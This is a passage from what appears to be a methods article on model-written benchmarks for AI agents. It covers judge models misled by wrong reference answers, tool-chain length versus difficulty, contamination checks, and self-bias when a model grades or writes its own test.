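A judge model may not detect when a gold chain is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on the inputs to tool calls, such as the vehicle ID in a request for a rental car. The judges tended to accept a value that appeared in the text they were given and reject one that didn't, even when it was correct.

In one experiment, an earlier tool call had returned a list of eight entries, one of which contained the correct value. Four judges were given only the first 1,000 characters of the list. When the correct entry was near the top, they scored correct values above wrong ones in 92% to 99.9% of comparisons. When it was at the end, and so cut off, this fell to between 40% and 49%, which is no better than chance. All four usually scored a wrong value that was visible above the correct one that wasn't, whereas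 a judge that only lacked information should have favored neither.

Ma and colleagues then gave the judges a short note with the expected value and changed only that value, from correct to wrong. On two benchmarks with mistakes made by real models, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58 points. If the gold chain for the Bergen item contains the coordinates of the Dutch town, a judge that sees it may therefore fail a solver that used the Norwegian city and pass one that repeated the mistake.

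Judges can also reject correct inputs that don't appear in the conversation. For example, if "rainfall_history" returns millimetres by default and the solver fills in "mm" without being asked, a judge might mark the input wrong. On one benchmark, the judges could see the full description of each tool, but they still accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation.

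These experiments cover only the inputs to calls, not the choice or order of tools. None of the judges was a general-purpose frontier model, and the largest that ran locally had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest 2026 models may be less easily misled.

Ma and colleagues improved the judgments by having a separate model read the full record and write down the expected value before seeing the value under review. With these notes, the four judges scored between 98.4% and 99.6% in the experiment with the hidden entry. A developer could check gold chains similarly, by having a model work out the inputs from the question and the tool outputs without seeing the stored chain. That model can also be wrong, and a judge will tend to follow its mistakes, so when its values differ from the gold chain, a person should decide which is right.

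## Does a longer tool chain mean a harder task?

Many developers base the difficulty label on the number of calls in the tool chain, so that one call is easy, several are medium and many are hard. OpenSciToolBench's four levels work this way. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), which describes a way to train agents on simulated tools, states that the number of tools and expected calls "directly determine the overall difficulty". On a scale like this, the Bergen item would be medium because its chain has three calls.

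The main argument for treating longer tool chains as harder is that errors compound. If a solver gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, it completes three steps about 86% of the time, ten steps 60% and twenty steps 36%. With p = 0.99, it completes ten steps 90% of the time, so a small improvement in the solver can turn a hard ten-step task into an easy one.

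Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this gives about 14 steps at p = 0.95 and 69 steps at p = 0.99.

### Why the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that a solver is equally accurate at every step, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that the solver never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their experiment contradicts it. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total, one word at a time. Most of the models almost always got the first step right, but accuracy fell as the task went on. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching step 15 without a mistake.

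Planting wrong totals earlier in the conversation led these models to make more mistakes later. Because errors make further errors more likely, a long task is harder for them than the formula predicts. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps. Even if it completed runs of that length only half the time, its accuracy per step would be about 99.97%, and it would complete ten steps 99.7% of the time, so for steps this simple, a task with ten calls is barely harder than a task with one.

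Other departures from the formula make long tasks easier. Suppose every failed call returns an error message and the solver can retry once, with the same 95% chance of success. It then completes each step 99.75% of the time and all ten steps about 98% of the time. But retries help only if the solver notices the mistake. If it sends "rainfall_history" the coordinates of the Dutch Bergen, it gets ordinary-looking data and no error message.

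Steps can also fail together. Suppose a solver gets the date format wrong in 5% of its runs, so that every call in those runs fails, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each call succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole chain, whether it has three calls or thirty.

Finally, some calls are much harder to get right than others. A solver with a 99% chance on each of ten calls completes the chain 90% of the time. With a 99% chance on each of two calls and a 60% chance on a third, it completes the chain only 59% of the time, although the ten-call chain would be labelled harder. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable a model will be over many steps.

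### The same number of steps in a different structure

In an audit of workflow difficulty, Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, kept the number of operations at eight and varied which operations had to come before others. The depth of a task is the length of its longest chain of operations that must follow one another. Two tasks with a depth of two could look like this:

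- The solver looks up the coordinates of four cities and then the rainfall in each. Each rainfall call needs only its own city's coordinates.
- The solver downloads four months of data and then calculates four statistics, each of which needs all four months.

Suppose a program tries the eight operations in random order and fails as soon as it tries one too early. In the first task, it has to get each of four pairs in the right order, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. In the second, all four downloads have to come before all four calculations. Of the 8! = 40,320 possible orders, 4! × 4! = 576 meet this condition, so the probability is 1/70. The two tasks have the same number of operations and the same length of longest chain, but the program is more than four times as likely to complete the first. These two measures are therefore not enough to determine a task's difficulty.

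The solvers in the main study were simple programs, not language models, and most had a deliberate weakness. The random program always succeeded at a depth of one and almost never at a depth of eight. Depth made almost no difference to the programs that followed the required order. For a program that could remember only two values, the success rate fell by about 49 percentage points when the number of values to track rose from one to eight. In a follow-up, this program's success rate fell from 13.4% to zero as the number of operations rose from four to sixteen. When the task displayed the current values after every step, the program never failed at any of these lengths.

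These results show that a longer task can be harder for one solver and no harder for another, but they can't show which weaknesses language models have. Anand, Wang and Du also ran a few tests with GPT-6 Luna, but these were too small to be conclusive. In one, it completed two of three tasks at a depth of one and all three at a depth of eight. In another, the published figures imply that it completed five of eight tasks at a depth of two and three of eight at a depth of eight.

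### Evidence that longer dependencies hurt

Much larger tests with language models suggest that long chains of dependencies make tasks harder. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 270 escape-room-style puzzles for *AgentEscapeBench*. A solver has to work out how unfamiliar tools fit together, pass the output of one to another and submit a final value. A puzzle's level is the number of tools and objects in it. The table gives the share of puzzles solved by people and by the three models that attempted every level.

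| Level | Fewest calls needed (average) | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 98.3% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 18.2 | 95.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 15 | 27.7 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 36.6 | 81.7% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| 25 | not reported | 80.0% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |

None of the sixteen models did better at a higher level than at a lower one. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain this, because at least one person solved each puzzle. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better at the top levels.

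The compounding formula fits the results for Claude Opus 4.6 better than those for GPT-5.4. Level 20 needs about four times as many calls as level 5, so the success rate at level 20 should be roughly the fourth power of the rate at level 5. That gives 66% for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the measured 71%, but 87% for GPT-5.4, far above the measured 53%. The formula also doesn't account for retries, which were common. At level 20, GPT-5.4 averaged 214 calls per puzzle.

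Guo and colleagues describe the levels as increasing "dependency depth", but higher levels add calls, clues to remember and tools to choose from as well as lengthening the longest chain. The scores can't separate the effects of these changes. When a call depended on earlier results, most models used the actual results 77% to 90% of the time at level 5. At level 20, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 48.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.6%. Otherwise, they guessed or used a result from the wrong step. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from carrying results forward, which a count of calls doesn't measure.

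### Calls made and calls needed

A developer without a reliable gold chain might count the calls that solvers make, but a high count doesn't always mean that the task needed many steps, because a solver that is stuck often keeps making calls. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 1,000 runs on tasks from four benchmarks, and failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of them. The exception was BFCL, which ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool.

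The relationship between run length and success can also reverse depending on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 coding agents and found that comparing one agent's runs on different tasks gave the opposite result to comparing different agents on the same task. Harder tasks lead to longer runs, so the first comparison mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the agent's approach.

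Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *E-Bench* that models making more calls tended to succeed more often. Their benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting service. They calculated the average number of calls and the average success rate for each of 11 models in each service. The correlation across these 33 pairs of averages was +0.57.

This correlation compares models and services rather than individual tasks, so it doesn't test whether tasks that need more calls are harder. Within a single service, every model faced the same tasks, so the correlations of +0.61 to +0.89 found there can only reflect differences between the models. The better models probably kept looking until they had all the information, while the weaker ones acted too early.

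Zheng, Zou and colleagues then let the models write code, so that one call could run a program containing many others. The average number of calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9, and the correlation between the number of calls and success changed to −0.36, though the tasks stayed the same. To test a label based on chain length, a developer would need to compare the number of calls each task requires with how often solvers fail it.

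### Making a task harder without a longer chain

A developer can make the Bergen item harder while keeping it at three tool calls. For example, the user might ask only whether March was "very wet", and explain what that means if the solver asks. The database might also contain a second station with a similar name and no data for March.

Keren and colleagues used changes like these in τᶜ-Bench, their harder extension of τ²-Bench. They report that Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 on a corrected version of τ²-Bench to 0.28–0.61 on the new tasks. These ranges aren't quite comparable, because the first leaves out a score of 0.72 on the original airline tasks, and the 0.28 is the share of tasks solved in all three attempts. Counting only single attempts and including every setting, the scores fell from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61.

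The average gold tool chain is also longer in the new tasks, rising from 2.8 to 11.4 calls for the airline, from 4.8 to 10.7 for the shop and from 4.5 to 6.5 for the telephone company. The fall in scores could therefore come from the longer chains, the vaguer users, the misleading records or a combination of these.

Keren and colleagues separated chain length from the other changes in an experiment with the airline and shop tasks. They took new tasks with clear instructions and had a model make them harder without changing the gold chain. Success rates were 36% to 55% lower when Gemini 3 Pro made the changes, and 16% to 37% lower when GPT-5.2 did. A longer chain can't explain these drops, because both versions of each task have the same gold chain.

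The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from vaguer users and how much from misleading records. Some of the drop might also come from tasks that became impossible or unclear. TASTE repeats its checks on each harder version, and Keren and colleagues inspected the 15 finished tasks that no model had solved and found them all valid. Tasks that a few models passed could still be faulty.

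Misleading options also make web tasks harder. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six web agents on finding items in simulated worlds, and all six did worse as the number of plausible wrong items increased. Success also generally fell as the shortest solution got longer, but the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI handled longer solutions better than Qwen3.5.

Chain length still somewhat predicts difficulty within τᶜ-Bench. Models scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with long gold chains than on those with short ones. But the type of call mattered at least as much. In the airline and shop tasks, scores were 16 to 31 points lower when a large share of the calls changed records instead of only reading them. Unlike a mistaken search, a mistaken booking can leave the database in the wrong state. Neither comparison controls for other differences between the tasks, so part of each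 gap may have another cause.

### Counting only the necessary steps

A chain can also be long because it contains steps that a solver could skip. *GRADS* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tries to leave these out when generating research questions. It links one fact to another only if a language model judges that a solver couldn't derive the second if the first were missing. A question's depth is the length of its longest chain of such links.

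By this measure, asking for the number of wet days in five cities instead of one makes the Bergen item broader but no deeper. The solver makes more calls, but it can work on each city separately. The item would become deeper if the solver had to find the wettest city and then look up who was its mayor at the time.

Yang and colleagues label a question easy if its depth is at most 3, medium if it is 4 or 5, and hard if it is 8 or more. On 335 questions, the rank correlation between depth and a solver's score was −0.45. It was −0.38 for the total number of facts and −0.17 for breadth, the number of separate branches that lead to the answer. But their system limits breadth at each level, and a quantity that varies little usually correlates more weakly, so the −0.17 may understate how much breadth matters.

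They also compared GRADS with three other ways of writing questions. The simplest is to prompt a model for questions of a certain difficulty. The other two, TaskCraft and WebShaper, expand a question in steps. The table shows the results for questions about software projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the solver and a maximum score of 1.

| Method | Average depth: easy, medium, hard | Average score: easy, medium, hard |
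|---|---|---|
| GRADS | 3.53, 5.50, 11.03 | 0.78, 0.72, 0.52 |
| Prompt only | 3.25, 4.35, 5.45 | 0.66, 0.54, 0.58 |
| TaskCraft | 1.20, 1.80, 2.55 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| WebShaper | 2.80, 2.30, 2.35 | 0.62, 0.75, 0.65 |

Only GRADS produced questions on which scores fell steadily from easy to hard. Scores also fell steadily on its physics and security questions, and with two weaker solvers. Each average comes from only 20 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the same order across subjects and solvers. Difficulty also depends on things other than depth, since Claude scored lower on WebShaper's "hard" questions, which had an average depth of 2.35, than on GRADS's deeper "easy" ones.

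The measure also depends on the judgment of the models that build the questions. No person checked whether each step was necessary, and the system writes each question from the same chain that sets its label. A developer could test the label more directly by removing the document behind one step and seeing whether solvers still find the answer. If they do, that step shouldn't count towards the question's depth.

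## Can the test be passed from memory?

The Bergen item is supposed to test whether a solver can look up rainfall records and count. A solver that remembers the number of wet days, or the item itself, can answer 4 without doing either. Contamination is this overlap between what an item tests and what a model saw in training. It can get into a model-written test in three ways.

| Leak | On the Bergen item | How to detect it |
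|---|---|---|
| The writer model copies an existing item | An older weather quiz already contains the question | Compare new questions with existing benchmarks, and search the web for them |
| The item asks for something solvers already know | The solvers trained on a news report that gives the number of wet days | Closed-book run |
| The finished item enters later training data | The developer posts the item online, and the next generation of models trains on it | Search the training data, or have a model rebuild a hidden part of the item |

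A check for one kind of leak can miss the others. An original question may still ask for a famous fact, and a question that no current model can answer from memory may be in next year's training data.

### Copies of existing questions

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two public reading tests, so the model could have copied the original questions. They took 50 of its questions for each test and compared them by hand with every human-written question about the same passage. None of the 50 questions for the negation test paraphrased an original, but nine of the 50 for the numerical test (18%) did.

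They concluded that the originals were unlikely to be a significant source of contamination. This conclusion is less certain for the numerical test, where a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 31%. Some of the matches may be coincidences, though. People had written up to 70 questions for a single passage, and a passage listing the prices of a few paintings allows a limited number of questions about price differences.

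For larger collections, a program can make the comparison. In *League of LLMs* (2025), a system in which models evaluate one another, the model-written mathematics questions shared an average of 5.11% of their five-word sequences with 9,322 existing questions. A low average doesn't rule out copying. If one question in twenty were an exact copy and the rest shared no sequences with existing questions, the average would be 5%. A developer should therefore look at the questions with the highest overlap.

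*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a check that searches the web for a question together with its gold answer, then uses a language model to judge whether the results contain the item or a near copy. Pages that contain only the underlying fact don't count as matches. The Bergen item would pass this check even if a weather site listed the number of very wet days in each month.

### Closed-book runs

A closed-book run tests for knowledge of the fact itself. The developer switches off web search and other tools, sends the solver the question without its document and scores the answer as usual. A second run includes the document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, use the difference between the two:

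gain = accuracy with the right documents − accuracy without them

On a good test of reading or searching, models score low without the documents and much higher with them. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three question sets, each in three versions. The table gives the range of the three models' accuracy without documents.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | QASC |
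|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 31–50% | 39–63% | 75–82% |
| New questions by GPT-4o mini | 18–31% | 35–42% | 32–53% |
| Originals with the names replaced, then filtered | 1–14% | 6–13% | 14–17% |

The prompt for the second version included an instruction to write questions that a model could not answer from memory, but this evidently wasn't enough. For the third version, GPT-4o mini replaced the people and places in each question and its document with ones that solvers were unlikely to know. The pipeline then discarded any question that a model answered correctly in at least one of three closed-book attempts.

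A low closed-book score can also be a sign of faulty items, since a solver rarely matches a wrong gold answer. Noticing this also requires a run with the right documents. In such a run, GPT-5 correctly answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43.2% of the versions with replaced names. Memory probably helped with the originals even when the documents were provided, but replacing the names may also have broken some questions.

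On multiple-choice tests, some closed-book successes are lucky guesses. If a solver knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its closed-book accuracy c is k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives:

k = (c − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A solver that scores 40% with four options can therefore recall about 20% of the answers, if it guesses blindly on the rest. But few solvers guess blindly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Blind guessing on the questions they missed without options would have raised the average to only about 63%. Part of the remaining gap may come from questions that make little sense without their options, but models can probably also rule out wrong options or recognise the right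 one. When they do, the formula overstates what they could recall without the options.

Lucky guesses also matter when a developer uses closed-book runs to filter items. Discarding an item after one success in three attempts works for open questions with unusual answers. On four-option questions, a solver that guesses afresh each time will succeed at least once in 58% of cases, so the filter would remove more than half of the items whose answers the solver doesn't know. A stricter rule is to discard an item only if the solver is right in all five attempts, with the options in a new order each time. Blind guessing would then remove about one item in a thousand.

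As with the no-tool runs described earlier, the result applies only to the solvers tested, and a later model may know more. A closed-book run is also not useful for a self-contained mathematics problem, because there is no document to remove.

A solver can also rely on memory even when it has the document. To detect this, *LastingBench* (2025) changes a question so that it contradicts the original, leaves the document unchanged and counts how often models still give the old gold answer. The Bergen item, for example, could ask how many days in March had 20 mm of rain or less. The old answer was 4 and March has 31 days, so the new answer would be 27. A solver that still answers 4 has either remembered the old item or misread the new one.

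### Writing from new documents

The usual defence is to write questions from documents published after the solving model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *YourBench* collected 7,368 public documents that appeared after 1 March 2025, including government, legal and medical texts, company documents, news and sports reports.

Newer models may have trained on some of the documents in a collection like this. GPT-5.2, for example, has a cutoff of August 2025, according to He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*. The stated cutoff may not be reliable. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, point out that developers may continue training a model after that date, and outsiders can rarely tell.

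New documents also contain old facts. An April 2026 article about a wet March might mention that Bergen lies on Norway's west coast, and the writer model might turn that into a question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) deals with this by separating two kinds of question. Half of its 400 questions depend on a fact specific to a news article from 17 or 18 November 2025, and the other half are general questions about the article's theme. Even some of the article-specific questions may be about events that could be expected from earlier reports.

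He and colleagues measured how often new material depends on old knowledge. They collected 901 fact-checked claims that had appeared in the last three months of 2025. Six models each wrote a fact-checking article about every claim from memory. A program compared the evidence in these articles with that in the professional ones. For each model, it flagged the claims for which all three measures of similarity were high enough.

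The share of flagged claims ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B. One flagged claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so a model could reject it without any recent news. Another flagged claim was about a law that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986.

These percentages are estimates, because text similarity is an imperfect sign of knowledge. On a sample of 180 claims, two of the three measures agreed with human judgments 76% and 82% of the time. Qwen3.5's training cutoff is also unknown, so the model may have trained on some of the news itself.

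With web search, the six models were 5.0 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate on the flagged claims than on the others, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The effect on a model's overall score is smaller, because most claims weren't flagged. Multiplying each model's gap by its share of flagged claims gives an increase of about 1 to 3 points. He and colleagues also report that a different model came first on the flagged claims than on the rest, but each model had its own set of flagged claims, so those rankings compare models on different questions.

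### The "Test of Time" experiment

If a model has memorised older material, it should be less accurate on questions from after its training cutoff. Researchers have found such drops in accuracy on several benchmarks and taken them as evidence of contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this way of detecting contamination works for model-written questions.

OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from a set of 20,277 mathematics and physics papers into questions that needed more than five steps of reasoning. The papers were posted on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, from May 2023 to June 2025. GPT-4.1 filtered out trivial and duplicate questions, and people then removed 47 more, which left 1,643. Eight models with different cutoffs answered these without web search. The table shows how each model's average monthly accuracy changed after its cutoff,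 in percentage points.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
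| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 cases, and the average change across all 16 was a gain of 2.19 points. On this evidence alone, the test looks free of contamination.

Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, with five blanks per paper. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With about 2,000 blanks, any one of these falls could be due to chance. Accuracy fell more, by 3.5 to 5.3 points, for three older models on blanks from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

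Rewording had a similar effect on other tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do worse on LiveCodeBench programming problems that appeared after their cutoffs. When o4-mini reworded these problems with new names and settings but the same solutions, scores no longer fell clearly after the cutoffs. On questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini's score fell by 7.6 points after its cutoff with the original wording and by 5.0 with the new wording. GPT-4's score fell by 1.0 point with the original wording but rose by 2.8 with the new wording.

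Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, whose developers publish that data. They used influence functions, which estimate which training documents most affect a model's answer, on a sample of 10,000 documents that included the 40 papers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document in 31 of 40 cases for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but in only seven for the model-written questions.

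Having read a paper may not help much with a long problem based on one of its theorems, and then the overlap does little harm. But it's also possible that memory helped with the older questions and the newer ones were easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more simple results. If memory added 3 points on the older questions and the newer ones were 5 points easier, accuracy would rise by 2 points after the cutoff, which is close to the actual average rise. A flat or rising curve therefore doesn't prove that a model-written test is clean, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does.

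A second model can help separate the effects of memory and difficulty. Suppose a model whose training cutoff is earlier than every question scores 30% on the older half of a test and 35% on the newer half. Memory can't explain this rise, so the newer half is probably easier. If a model that trained on the older material scores 40% and 42%, its rise is 3 points smaller than expected, and those 3 points may be the advantage it got from memory on the older half.

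### When the test enters the training data

Once a developer publishes a test, its items can end up in the training data of later models. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues could check it directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), they report that the data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

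Reworded copies are harder to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent training example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they checked from the programming site CodeForces. This is partly because many of these exercises are common tasks, such as turning a nested list into a flat one. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent examples, because most filters look for matching text.

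Three models were trained on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded versions of items from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. By the end of training, they scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half than models trained without the reworded items. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

When developers publish some of their items and keep the rest secret, training on the public items may raise scores on the secret ones if the same prompt produced both. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave no such benefit, so this doesn't always happen. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting scores on a separate test of the same skill, because a model that improves on only one of the two may have learned the format.

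Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders usually need an indirect test. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%.

A successful reconstruction doesn't prove that a model has seen the item. Four antidotes as options, for example, suggest a question about poisoning. The models that reconstructed the most questions were also the most accurate. Memorization could explain this, but a more capable model is also better at inferring a question from its options. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a related test in which models guess a missing part of an item. The models succeeded less often on new model-written items than on older benchmarks, though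 the missing parts may also have been less predictable. A developer can estimate how much of a model's success comes from inference by running the same test on questions written that day.

### Does rewording the items help?

Rewording an old test is cheaper than writing a new one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing it on five benchmarks. They took ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that showed no signs of having seen the tests, then deliberately trained them on the original items. They judged each method by two measures:

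- Fidelity is the share of items on which a model that hasn't seen the test gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewording.
- Resistance is the share of reworded items on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

Resistance should be high if knowing the old items gives no advantage on the new ones. These are some of the MMLU results after the milder of two training procedures.

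| Change to the items | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Combine six kinds of change | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Write a new question to test recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Replacing words with synonyms and back-translation barely helped. Of the 16 methods meant to preserve the meaning, none had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all the benchmarks. The four methods that produce a different question did better on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but a language model must then supply a new gold answer, which may be wrong.

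Heavy rewording can also invalidate the original gold answer. One question asked at what age people can vote. The reworded version added "in the United States", which made the gold answer incorrect.

In *Test of Time*, light rewording removed the fall in accuracy on LiveCodeBench. Sun and colleagues found that models which had memorised a test usually kept much of their advantage after such changes. The studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that rewording can hide contamination in a before-and-after comparison without removing the advantage it gives.

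A program can also generate new items for every test. Musawi and Lu do this with Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Nobody can memorise every possible message, but familiarity still helps. In December 2024, GPT-4o solved 82% of the ciphers that used ordinary English words and a shift of three, the most common shift online. It solved 34% when the shift was nine, and 16% when the shift was three but the words were nonsense. For the Bergen item, a program could pick a new town and a recent month each time and count the wet days from the latest records. A solver might still remember how to do the task, but it would have to look up the rainfall.

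## Does the test favour its writer, and does it rank models as human-written tests do?

Self-bias is the extra score or rank that a model gets on a test it wrote itself. Suppose the model that wrote the Bergen item missed the day with 20.4 mm of rain and stored 4 as the gold answer. If it later takes its own test, it may miss the same day again and be marked right, while another model that correctly answers 5 is marked wrong.

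### Measuring self-bias

A high score on one's own test isn't enough to show self-bias, because the test may just be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

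Suppose a model scores 66% on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 60%, and 72% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 72%. Its relative score is 1.10 on its own test and 1.00 on the human-written one, so its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests with BenchMaker, which comes from largely the same team. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, compared with MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, compared with MMLU-Pro. On a test where the reference models average 60%, this gives the writer an advantage of about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

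Some of the seven models did worse on almost every model-written test than their scores on the human-written one would suggest. A statistical check pointed to contamination of the human-written tests, flagging two models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro, including GPT-4o. An inflated score on the human-written test makes a model's self-bias look too small. It also raises the reference average, which makes the other models' self-bias look too large.

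These distortions cancel out in the average over all seven writers, because the writers were also the reference models and their relative scores on any test average exactly 1, whichever of them had seen it before. The 0.103 therefore means that the writers scored on average 10.3% above the group on their own tests. The figures for individual models are less reliable.

### Wrong answers, topics and style

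A model that writes a test could score higher on it because the answer key contains its own mistakes, because it chose topics it is good at, or because it finds its own wording easy to understand. Yuan and colleagues measured each effect with a different mix of human-written and model-written material.

| Source of the advantage | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
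| Wrong gold answers | Human questions with the model's answers | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by a stand-in for people | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | Human questions and answers, reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the measured self-bias of 0.103, so the effects must overlap or the method must overstate some of them. The effect of wrong answers is the most likely to be overstated, because a model probably makes more mistakes on other people's competition problems than on problems it has written and checked itself.

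OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators, because hiring people for every combination was impractical. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as a writer, part of the effect of wrong answers will be counted under choice of topics. This is a particular concern for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are also OpenAI models. But the effect of wrong answers is so much larger than the other two that this is unlikely to change the order.

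A short proof in the same paper explains why wrong answers in the key help the model that wrote them. For example, a question might have two possible answers, 4 and 5, with model A answering 4 in 80% of attempts and model B in 30%. If one attempt by A sets the answer key and another is graded against it, the two agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two attempts by B agree 58% of the time, but an attempt by A agrees with one by B only 38% of the time. Each model therefore scores higher against its own key than against the other's, whichever answer is correct.

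The proof shows that this holds on average over a group of models, but individual models can be exceptions. A model that answers "4" in 60% of attempts agrees with itself 52% of the time, but it agrees 60% of the time with a rival that always answers "4". The advantage also shrinks as models become more alike. Since strong models share many errors, a wrong gold answer from one of them can also raise the scores of closely related models.

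### How a writer can overtake a better model

Faulty items can reverse a ranking, because the model that wrote the test usually repeats its own errors and a better rival rarely makes them. The formula for the effect of faulty items is (1 − e)a + em, where e is the share of gold answers that are wrong. If 10% are wrong, e = 0.10.

| | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Share of wrong gold answers matched (m) | Observed score |
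|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 + 0.08 = 0.890 |
| Rival | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.855 + 0.01 = 0.865 |

The rival scores 5 points higher on the sound items but 2.5 points lower on the full test. Nearly all of the distortion is in the rival's score, which is 8.5 points too low.

These accuracies are invented, but the error rate is realistic. On average, o3-mini judged 12.3% of the gold answers in the seven writers' mathematics tests to be wrong.

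The writer overtakes the rival when e times the difference in m is greater than (1 − e) times the difference in a. In this example, that happens once more than 6.7% of the gold answers are wrong. If 3% were wrong and the values of m stayed the same, the writer could overtake only a rival less than about 2.2 points better. An advantage of that size could still decide which of two leading models comes first.

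### When the writer is also the judge

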